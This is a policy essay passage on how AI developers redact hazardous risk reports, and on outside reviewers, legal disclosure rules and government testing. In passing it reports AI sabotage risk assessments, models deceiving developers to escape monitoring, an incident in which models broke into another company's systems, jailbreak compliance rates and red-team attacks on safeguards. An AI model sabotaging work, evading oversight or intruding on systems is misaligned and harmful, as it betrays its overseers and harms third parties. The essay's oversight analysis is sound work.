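Careless redaction can also help readers guess the missing detail. Suppose the power operator's website has a photograph of the system, with blue, grey, orange, purple and white panels. The developer blacks out only the colours, so the public version says that volunteers took one panel for the controls and never tried another. The group now knows that one of the five panels is the right one, so a random guess has a 20% chance of finding it. If each black box is as wide as a four-letter word, only blue and grey fit, and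 the chance rises to 50%. Replacing both sentences about the panels with a marker of standard length avoids this.

Earlier versions of a document can also reveal a passage that has been removed. Anthropic publishes "redlines" of most new versions of its policy, showing what changed from the version before. Redlines are very useful for noticing when a company has weakened a promise. But if a developer removed a dangerous detail from a threat model and then published a redline, the redline would show attackers exactly what was removed. It would be safer to announce that the document had changed and give the marked-up version only to people who may see the full text.

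Redacted text sometimes remains in the file. In a PDF, a black rectangle may cover the words without deleting them, so a reader can copy the hidden text and paste it into another document. Search engines and AI systems that process the file may also read it, even if no one intends them to. Comments, tracked changes, image descriptions and automatically generated tables of contents can also preserve deleted material.

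The safest method is to replace the passage with a marker in a copy of the original document, then create a new file from that copy. Someone other than the editor should then extract all the text from the new file and search it for the names and phrases that were meant to be removed. Headings need the same care, because the title of a secret appendix may itself be sensitive. In its February report, Anthropic replaced the title of the missing appendix with "[Appendix redacted]" in both the table of contents and the text.

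A public version can also be too vague for any evidence to disprove. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible" in February and, according to thezvi, rated it low in its August report. Readers can see that the rating has gone up, but they can't tell from the wording whether the estimated risk has risen by a tenth or tenfold. The increase also partly reflects greater uncertainty rather than new evidence of danger.

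If the developer in the invented case wrote that the threat to the power operator is "limited", no discovery about the blue panel would contradict it. If it wrote instead that the expected damage without AI help is below $30 million a year, the checker who knew about the warning sign could reply that her estimate is $60 million. The developer's figure would be nearly useless to the group. To avoid making a rough guess look precise, a developer can publish a range and explain how uncertain it is.

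### A checklist for judging a public version

These questions are for an outside reader, though a developer could usefully try them on a draft:

1. Does each gap have a mark that gives its subject and rough length?
2. Does each mark give a reason, and can you imagine how an attacker would use that kind of information?
3. Which conclusions depend on the missing passages, and does the developer say whether those conclusions would hold without them?
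4. Are there enough numbers to repeat the main calculation and to judge whether the test was big enough?
5. For each general statement, what finding would show that it was wrong?
6. Does the developer list the evidence it relied on but did not include, such as internal tests and incidents?
7. Do the actor, the harm and the hardest step match those in the developer's other documents, and if not, does it explain why?

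## Sharing the full version with vetted reviewers

Readers of the public version can't tell how much the missing passages matter. A vetted reviewer who reads the full version can judge this and tell the public whether she agrees with the conclusions. For this to work, the developer has to choose someone who is able to find the developer's mistakes and free to report them, and the reviewer has to explain her verdict without revealing what the developer withheld.

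The practice is new. Anthropic calls its external reviews an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing a risk report.

### Choosing reviewers

The threat model for the power operator needs reviewers with several kinds of expertise. An engineer who has protected power companies might notice that getting in at step 2 is much harder than the developer thinks. A statistician would see that 20 volunteers are too few. Someone who tests AI models would ask how hard the developer tried to get useful help from the model. If the developer picks five AI researchers because it already knows them, all five may miss the problem with step 2.

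Anthropic looks for reviewers with significant experience testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and thinks it particularly important that they know how such tests can mislead. Its criteria don't mention expertise in a particular kind of harm, though it may divide a report among several reviewers by subject.

To avoid conflicts of interest, the reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the people who carry out the review or anyone above them in the organisation. These people also can't be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewer and needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

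Anthropic also wants reviewers with good reasons to be candid, which rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The word "entirely" makes this requirement easy to meet. An organisation that earns half its income from three AI companies would pass, even though it would have a lot to lose by writing a harsh review.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) suggest further safeguards that are already common in nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing. Reviewers could wait a while before taking a job with a company they had assessed, and different people could carry out successive reviews. They also want reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest and refuse any payment that depends on the result. But they think it would be impractical to exclude everyone with past connections to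 an AI company, because so few people have the right expertise. Rotating reviewers also has a drawback when the document is hazardous, because each new reviewer is another person who knows what it contains.

### When Anthropic must get a review

Anthropic must get a full external review only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. A report is significantly redacted if a public reader could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

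Neither condition mentions weapons. If a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon but could not automate AI research, the review would be optional, even if Anthropic redacted so much about the model's safeguards that no outsider could judge them. The rule therefore misses some of the reports where information hazards most justify redaction and where the public most needs someone to check.

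The Long-Term Benefit Trust can fill this gap. Since Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report. The current version of the policy also lets it request a review of particular sections, in public or in private. According to thezvi, the trust did not request a review of the August report, and he thinks it should at least request one for the next report.

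### Giving reviewers access

Anthropic gives reviewers generous access. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust getting it, and every section must go to at least one reviewer. Anthropic can withhold a passage from reviewers if the law forbids sharing it or if sharing it would make Anthropic lose a legal right, but not merely because the passage is sensitive or might leak. The other grounds for redacting the public version don't apply to reviewers.

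When a report is divided among reviewers, fewer people see each secret. If only the engineer reads the paragraph on newcomers' mistakes, one outsider knows about the blue panel instead of five. But an engineer who receives only the pages on step 3 can't notice that step 2 is the real obstacle. At least one reviewer should see how all the steps fit together, even if she doesn't see the test materials.

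Reviewers normally sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's published terms don't specify how reviewers must store what they receive, so a document could still be stolen from a careful reviewer's poorly protected laptop. Charnock and colleagues list measures a developer could add, such as checking reviewers' backgrounds, lending them company computers, logging what they open and forbidding copies outside the building. They warn that a developer can take this too far. A developer that controls a reviewer's notes, for example, may be able to see which problems she is pursuing before she is ready to raise them.

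Court proceedings can also expose a document. Charnock and colleagues point out that an unredacted report may become subject to compelled disclosure once a developer has shared it. The agreement can require the reviewer to warn the developer of any legal demand for the report, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep the material confidential.

Reviewers also need answers to their questions, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows. Anthropic had asked 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given answers that suggested it might, and Anthropic had gone back to them to clarify. When METR asked about this, it learned that one of the five, whom Anthropic had counted as a no, had never directly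 answered the question.

This mistake was in how Anthropic had summarised its evidence, so an unredacted copy of the report would not have shown it. A reviewer of the power operator's threat model should likewise be able to ask for the 20 volunteers' individual results as well as the two missing sentences.

This process takes time. METR received the supplementary material on 6 March 2026 and delivered its review 52 days later. Anthropic now asks for public comments within 30 days, which may be difficult with a 186-page report.

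### Publishing a verdict without the secret

Anthropic asks reviewers to assess its evidence and reasoning, say where they disagree and recommend ways to reduce the risk. It also asks them four questions about the redactions. The last column of the table shows how a reviewer might answer these questions for the two sentences about the blue panel.

| Subject | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
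| Scope | What is the general nature and extent of the redactions? | Two sentences on which part of the system volunteers misread |
| Justification | Do you agree with the public reasons for them? | Yes, because naming the part would help an attacker |
| Balance | Do they strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency? | Yes, because all the figures are still public |
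| Materiality | Are any of them material to your disagreements with the report? | Yes, because the mock system makes step 3 look harder than it is |

The fourth answer is the most useful to the public and also the most useful to the group. It shows that the developer's 10% chance of success at step 3 is too low, and therefore that the operator is an easier target than the public version suggests. The reviewer could reduce the hazard by describing the effect on the conclusion without naming the step:

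> We put the expected damage at about three times the developer's figure, for reasons that depend partly on redacted material.

Readers can still see that the disagreement is large. The group learns that the attack may be easier than it thought, but not where.

The question about materiality covers only redactions that bear on the reviewer's disagreements. If she agrees with everything, she can answer "no" even though the redacted passages are what convinced her. A public reader might then assume that the passages were unimportant, even though the conclusion depends on them. A careful reviewer would say whether she would have reached the same verdict from the public version alone.

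Beyond protecting confidential information, reviewers can publish whatever they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's assessments. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), dealt with the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's work. Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text and asked both METR and an internal Anthropic team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

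| Date | Subject | What METR could read | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts | Agreed with Anthropic's assessment |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, including five passages missing from the public text; a draft internal review; answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found some of the supporting claims weak |
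| May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models | A confidential supplement to the February risk report, plus the material from March | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

The May verdict is the most informative because METR separated the conclusion from the argument for it. Anthropic had relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff. The most reassuring answer they could give to the crucial question was that the model had less than a 50% chance of meeting the threshold within three months, so the same answer covered a 1% risk and a 49% risk. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research.

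METR also relied on post-release experience in March. METR (2026) would have been less confident in its verdict on sabotage if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model. A reviewer judging the same documents before release might not have agreed.

For both of its 2026 reviews, METR published one version reviewing the report it had received and another that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The original May review lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue, and METR explains in an appendix to the updated review why it removed that issue. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original. If METR had published only the updated version without the appendix, readers would have thought Anthropic's first draft was better than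 it was.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's May review. METR disclosed this, along with its confidentiality agreement and Anthropic's right to redact the review, and said that Anthropic made no redactions. METR hopes to limit Anthropic to redactions in future. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so if Anthropic had vetoed the review, people could at least have noticed that it never appeared.

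These reviews depend on the developer answering honestly. After the first one, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on trust and that its methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game the process.

### Who reviews the chemical and biological sections

METR did not review the two sections of the February risk report on chemical and biological weapons because it says it lacks the relevant expertise. It acknowledges that those sections might show that the risk of automated research in those fields is very low. Its review therefore did not cover any of the seven marked redactions in the part on safeguards against known weapons. METR gave no opinion on whether Anthropic had good reasons for those redactions or whether they hid anything that would change the conclusion.

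This is a serious gap, because public readers are least able to check a report where information hazards are greatest. It also shows that a developer can truthfully say an independent organisation has reviewed its risk report when no outsider has reviewed the most hazardous part, so readers should check which sections the review covered.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* refers to a report by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on a recent Anthropic risk report. It cites SecureBio for the idea that an outside assessor could see all the confidential data behind a conclusion, ask follow-up questions and then state publicly how large the risk is. The assessor would not have to repeat the tests or publish the data.

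But the release of Mythos 5.1 did not include that kind of review. Anthropic gave outside organisations a nearly finished version of the model to assess other risks, such as those from AI acting autonomously, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks. Its conclusion about novel weapons relied heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic on the public evidence but still found the lack of independent checking highly concerning.

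A biologist with the expertise to review the full version already knows most of the hazardous facts, so it tells her less than it would tell a novice. But she is better able to use whatever is new to her, such as which route the developer's own experts thought most likely to work. The developer can limit that risk by giving her only the reasoning and results for the part she knows best, and by having a second specialist check how the parts fit together.

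A specialist may also help more by asking questions than by reading the report. When Anthropic wrote the February report, it did not yet know that its filters against biological weapons were off on the contractors' platforms. The Next Web considered this lapse more serious than the later change in Anthropic's misalignment rating. A reviewer might have led Anthropic to find the lapse sooner by asking for a list of every place where people could use the models, with proof that the filters were running in each.

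### How METR handled four companies' secrets

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR wrote its own assessment rather than commenting on a developer's. It examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which let it see confidential evidence. METR first gave each company a private report. According to METR (2026), the companies could then approve which of their confidential evidence it made public, but had no editorial control over what it wrote.

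This meant a company could refuse to let METR publish a fact but could not make it change a conclusion that depended on that fact. At the start of the report, METR stated that, except where the text says otherwise, no redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues note that METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Anthropic's current rule for its own reports is more precise because it requires a mark for every redaction. But readers can learn from METR's statement whether the missing material would have changed the result, which they could not learn from marks alone. Having both would serve readers best, although in a report on several companies, attackers could use the marks to identify which one had something to hide.

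METR's statement is only as reliable as its judgement about what is important. A company might approve all the reassuring evidence for publication and refuse the rest one item at a time. Each refusal could seem minor even if together they gave the public too favourable a picture. To guard against this, a reviewer could check whether the published evidence would lead readers to roughly the same estimate of risk as the full evidence, and say so if it would not.

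### Publishing the findings of embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees doing the same kind of work. METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. The chief executives of both developers have since promised to host more assessments.

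Charnock and colleagues set out four ways of reporting the results. The last column applies them to the power operator.

| Option | What the public learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that an assessment took place | None |
| Statement | The developer, the purpose and the dates | "We examined the power operator threat model in March." |
| Summary report | Also the scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | "The test is too small and the developer underestimates the damage." |
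| Detailed report | Also the methods, evidence and reasoning | "With 20 volunteers, the test would pass about 41% of models that double the chance of success." |

Charnock and colleagues worry that people would take a bare statement that a review took place as evidence that the developer's practices were adequate. They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would have a limited right to redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would control the text and say whether any redaction was material.

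In this example, the detailed report would add almost no hazard, because the extra content is statistics. Much of what reviewers criticise is equally low in hazard. METR's main complaints in May were that the survey's answer options were too coarse, that staff may be poor judges of such questions, and that Anthropic's argument had gaps. METR could explain all of this without harming anyone. Choosing between a summary and a detailed report is harder when the reviewer's objection depends on the hazardous detail itself, as it does with the blue panel.

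A developer might also ask for an exit clause, which would let it block publication of the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. This could persuade a nervous developer to take part. But if readers saw three full reports and then only the purpose and dates of a fourth assessment, they would suspect that the fourth had gone badly.

The limits on redaction need careful wording too. In the OpenAI investigation, OpenAI could redact any confidential information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues describe a narrower right that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. It would let developers redact material that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. An unfavourable safety finding is often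 commercially sensitive as well, so a rule that protected trade secrets but not reputation would be harder to abuse.

Charnock and colleagues focus mainly on how developers use AI internally, but having evaluators work on site could also help with hazardous threat models. An evaluator could look at the mock system, see that it lacks the real one's warning sign, and tell the staff who built it. Nobody would have to write down which panel matters or send that information outside the building.

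### A data archive with an application process

In the arrangements so far, the developer invites the reviewers. Wittmann and colleagues needed a different arrangement for their 2025 paper in *Science*, on how well the software that screens synthetic DNA orders handles AI-designed proteins. Other scientists would want to check and build on the work for years, but some of the data and code could help people evade the screening.

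Anyone can read the paper. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the sensitive material and sorts it into tiers by hazard. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms before they receive anything. Material can be released once the risk has fallen, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS can't continue.

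Such an archive could reach people a developer would never think to invite. The retired engineer who could spot the problem with step 2 might read the public version, suspect a mistake and apply for the detailed steps. She would not need the test materials, so the archive could put them in a higher tier. The developer would not decide whether she got access, so it would have a harder time keeping out critics.

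But IBBIS has to judge strangers' intentions from an application, and a plausible applicant might be lying or careless. The archive would also create another copy of the material for someone to steal. It seems best suited to information that many people have a legitimate use for, such as data for improving DNA screening. Perhaps a dozen people would want the marking scheme for the power operator's test, and the developer could contact them directly.

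### How many readers can keep a secret

The comparison of open, closed and tiered release assumed a 5% annual risk that five reviewers would leak the paragraph on newcomers' mistakes. That corresponds to a 1% risk for each reader. If readers leak independently of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* readers leaks in a year is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The 1% is a guess, and independence is a strong assumption because readers often share risks. For example, a thief might break into the one server that holds everybody's copy. The last column of the table shows the result if half of each reader's risk comes from a shared event like this and the other half is specific to that reader.

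| Readers | Chance of a leak if independent | Chance if half the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 10.0% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 63.5% |

When reviewers share some of the risk, a large group looks safer than the simple formula suggests, because one bad event accounts for many of the possible leaks. Separating shared risk from individual risk also helps the developer decide where to spend its money. Better server protection reduces the shared risk, while vetting and training reduce the risk from individual reviewers.

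Other departures from independence make a large group more dangerous. When only five people have read a document, each knows they will be suspected if it leaks. With 200 readers, a leaker is harder to identify and may feel safer, so the risk per person could rise with the number of readers. Small differences between copies would restore some of the deterrent by showing whose copy had leaked.

Anthropic has committed to sharing its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. If each employee had a 1% chance of leaking a report in a given year, a leak that year would be likely. For the yearly chance of a leak to be 5%, each employee's chance would have to be about 1 in 3,900. That may be realistic for employees with good jobs to lose and company computers that log what they do, but nobody outside Anthropic can check.

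Whichever figure is right, the risk of employees leaking the paragraph affects the case for outside reviewers. If 200 employees each have a 1% risk, adding five reviewers with the same risk raises the chance of a leak from 86.6% to 87.3%. With $2 million a year at stake, the reviewers add about $13,000 in expected damage, compared with about $100,000 if nobody else had read the paragraph. The developer would then have little reason to refuse outside review for fear of leaks. If the employees' combined risk is only 5%, the same five reviewers raise it to about 9.7%. Even then, they add less than $100,000 in expected damage, while the flaw they might find is worth an expected $800,000.

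Having 200 readers is useful because a developer would find it hard to mislead all of them. But the report's writers know how many colleagues will read it, and may leave out the most dangerous details altogether. A reviewer could then receive an unredacted full version and still not learn which panel the volunteers misread. She should ask what the writers chose not to write down, and offer to hear the answer in person.

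## Sharing with governments and meeting legal disclosure rules

Vetted reviewers see what a developer agrees to show them, but a government can demand information by law. Some agencies also hold secrets that a developer would need to get its threat model right. Officials can do far more with a hazardous document than a reviewer can, both to defend against an attack and to carry one out.

### Four sets of rules

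The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a way to meet these duties. The code is voluntary, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways.

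Three American states have passed their own laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as largely modelled on the other two. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

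The table shows the position in October 2026.

| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Rules from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Developer must publish | Summaries of its safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments with each new model | As California | As California, plus a redacted audit report |
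| Grounds for withholding from the public | Keeping safeguards and security effective; sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | As California | As California |
| Duty to explain redactions | None stated | Yes, as far as is safe | Yes, as far as is safe | Yes, as far as is safe |
| Duty to keep material | Records of tests and safeguards, 10 years after release | Redacted text, 5 years | Redacted text, 5 years | Redacted text, 5 years; full audit report, 5 years after the model's last use |
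| Authority receives | Full model report; incident reports | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | As California | As California, plus the redacted audit report |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Public-records requests | Confidentiality duties, but no automatic exemption | Reports to the state are exempt | Reports to the state are exempt | Reports to the state are exempt |

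If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three state laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

### What reaches the public

None of these rules forces a developer to publish a threat model. The state laws require a framework explaining how the developer sets its danger thresholds, along with summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. They don't specify how detailed a summary has to be, so a sentence calling the risk "limited" might be enough.

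The states' grounds for redaction are narrower than Anthropic's, which are open-ended. A redaction must be necessary to protect one of the interests in the table or to comply with another law. The developer must also describe the redaction's character and justification, as far as the reason for redacting allows. The marker in the redacted paragraph about the power operator would probably meet this requirement. If even that marker would help an attacker, the developer could say less.

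A developer covered by these laws therefore can't delete a passage from a document it has to publish without marking the deletion. But if it never wrote the passage down, it has nothing to mark, which is also true under Anthropic's own rules.

The duty to keep redacted text is still useful. If someone suspects years later that the developer used public safety as an excuse to hide a weak test, the original text would show whether it did. The state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. In New York and Illinois, the penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It is unclear whether a false reason for a redaction would count as a forbidden statement.

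The definition of catastrophic risk may keep more from the public than redactions do. The three state laws define it as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A risk counts only if it also involves an AI model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

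The invented threat model fails this test for two reasons. An attack on the power operator would cause exactly $1 billion of damage, and the law requires more than that. Even if the damage were $5 billion, the risk would not count, because the attackers would be people using an AI model for advice, so the model would not be acting without human oversight. The developer could therefore keep the whole threat model to itself without breaking any of the three laws. The risk would count if an AI agent carried out the same attack on its own and did $1.1 billion of damage. The EU Code is broader because it treats help with large-scale cyberattacks as a systemic risk, whether or not a human directs them.

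The states also exclude the risk from information a model provides if that information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Like RAND's availability test, this exclusion would clear a model that picked the one useful route out of a thousand public pages.

### What reaches officials

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, is entitled to much more than any of the three states. Under the Code, a developer gives the office a model report that includes the results of its risk modelling, the tests it ran and the limits of its safeguards. The developer must also supply random samples of test inputs and outputs, and more if the office asks. It may redact the report only where national security laws require this, and may not withhold anything from the office on grounds of public safety or trade secrets.

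The timing is less impressive, because the report isn't due until the developer puts the model on the market, and officials might first see it on the day everyone else gets access to the model. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

Large developers must send the states summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A three-month schedule could be too slow. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A developer could therefore start using such a model and announce it before the next summary was due.

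Incident reports differ even more. Reports to the states cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short, plain statement of what happened. Reports under the EU Code eventually cover the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the inputs that led to the harm and how anyone got round the safeguards. This detail is valuable to an investigator, but it could also show someone how to repeat the incident. The report is the most hazardous document under the Code, and it could be one of the most widely shared because it may go to national authorities as well as the AI Office.

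The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives outside auditors more access than it gives the state. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer can make the auditor work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The state gets a redacted copy of the audit report, and if officials ask for access to the report, the developer can still redact it. The law protects any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests, but it never requires the developer to hand one over.

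The law firm Akerman argues that the Illinois audit would provide what California and New York lack, a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. But the auditor checks only compliance. If a developer commits in its framework to testing the hardest step and then tests step 3, the auditor may be satisfied even if step 2 is actually the hardest.

Exemptions from public-records laws stop an attacker from obtaining these reports by request, as anyone could once obtain the accident scenarios of American chemical plants. But California can pass an incident report to the federal government, which would have to rely on exemptions in federal law, not California's, if someone then asked for it. In New York, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts risk assessments submitted under its section on publication, but the duty to submit them is in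 its section on reporting. The office that runs the law can write rules, and it should clear up this discrepancy before the first summaries arrive.

California, New York and Illinois will also publish annual reports that combine and anonymise information about incidents. The first reports are due after 1 January 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and in 2029 in Illinois. Few companies are large enough to be covered, so readers may still guess which one had an incident.

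### The proposals of 2024

Much of this follows the 2024 paper *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, in which Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, other developers and outside experts. Each audience would receive what it could use, since an official deciding whether to regulate and a rival company whose model may have the same flaw need different information.

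O'Brien, Ee and colleagues worked out one part of this the same year in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. They borrowed from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker before telling the public. In their scheme, a finder, usually the developer, discovers that a model can do something dangerous and reports it to a coordinator in government, who decides how serious it is. Defenders then get whatever they need to prepare.

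Suppose the developer finds that its new model doubles the chance of success at step 3. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the agency responsible for power companies' security, and that agency warns the operator. The operator can retrain its staff and put a warning sign on the blue panel before the model's release, and the public learns nothing until the operator has finished.

Governments have since adopted the first half of this scheme, giving developers legal duties to report to an authority and confidential channels for doing so. A 2023 executive order required some American developers to report safety test results to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which left the states to act. In March 2025, member companies of the Frontier Model Forum also announced an agreement to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats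 and worrying capabilities.

Under the state laws, a developer that merely discovers a dangerous ability does not have to report it as an incident. A "critical safety incident" generally requires that someone has already been harmed. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The EU Code does better. It requires a developer to update its model report when a change in the model's abilities undermines the developer's earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable.

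Warnings may also fail to reach the companies that need them to defend themselves. The state laws let officials forward incident reports to other parts of government but provide no way to pass them to private companies. The power operator, which has the most use for the warning, might therefore be the last to receive it.

### Voluntary testing by government institutes

Two government bodies test models by agreement with developers. The UK set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) replaced an earlier institute in 2025. That institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

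Companies can give governments much deeper access than the law requires. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI says it gave British testers unreleased versions of its safeguards against biological misuse, versions of its models that would not refuse requests, and its internal guidance on what to block. The testers, who were trying to defeat the safeguards, sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. None of the three state laws would have produced this exchange, which depended on testers and engineers trading results over months.

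CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, is closer to coordinated disclosure in software. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take over the agent's session, and combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. It told the public what an attacker could have done only after the fix, when the information was of little use to attackers.

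What the institutes publish afterwards varies a good deal. In its May 2024 update on model testing, the UK institute reported on five publicly available models but identified them only by colour. Some of them answered more than 600 unpublished chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctoral training. Readers could learn that some models had reached this level without attackers finding out which one to choose, but customers and regulators couldn't tell whose models they were either.

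Six months later, the British and American institutes named the model in a joint report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with results for biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation which found that the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI did not need permission for this evaluation because DeepSeek had released the model's weights.

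When access is voluntary, a developer that expects a damaging public report can decline the next test, so an institute may have to choose between publishing more and keeping its access. If it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found no problem, ran out of time or chose to withhold its findings. At a minimum, an institute could disclose which model it tested, when, and for what type of risk, and state whether the developer's published conclusion is consistent with what it saw. That last statement would need care, because refusing to make it would also reveal something.

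### When the government holds the secret

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual roles, because the US government knows which details would help someone build a bomb and the law forbids it to tell most people. A developer that wants its model to withhold those details doesn't know exactly what they are. It has to guess, and it risks missing dangerous conversations if the guess is too narrow or blocking physics students if it is too broad.

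Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, found a way around this in 2025. *Developing Nuclear Safeguards for AI Through Public-Private Partnership* describes the work. NNSA's experts tested Claude models for about a year in a secure environment where they could ask about classified matters. They then drew up and gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. An Anthropic employee told *Wired* that the list was controlled but not classified, so engineers without security clearances could use it.

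Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into the two kinds. The partners tested it on conversations written by an AI model, so NNSA didn't need to read real customers' messages. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous conversations and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of about 96%.

Each side therefore lacked some information the other had. NNSA could see the classified knowledge, the list and the model's answers. Anthropic could see the list, the classifier and its own users' conversations, but not the classified reasoning behind the list. The public received an account of the method and the scores. Neither organization had to reveal its most sensitive material, which is about the best result tiered disclosure can achieve.

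Readers can still do some checking with the published scores. If the classifier missed 5.2% of the dangerous conversations and raised no false alarms, an overall error rate of about 4% means that roughly three-quarters of the test conversations were dangerous. In real use, nearly all conversations are harmless, so false alarms matter much more than they did in the test. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations has a 37% chance of flagging none in a sample of 100. Anthropic reported false alarms in real use when events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and said that a second check using more context resolved them.

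Outsiders cannot judge whether the list is complete. If NNSA's experts left out one kind of dangerous question, Anthropic would build a classifier that missed it, and testing would not reveal the gap if the test conversations came from the same list. To check for gaps, another cleared expert could write test questions without seeing the list, then report only how many the classifier caught.

### An official threat model for nuclear plants

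The US government has also published part of a threat model for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear power plants to be able to defeat the attackers described in its "design basis threat". The public regulation describes well-trained, determined attackers who may have help from an insider and may use vehicle bombs or cyberattacks. The NRC restricts the details, such as the number of attackers and the size of their bombs, to people who need them.

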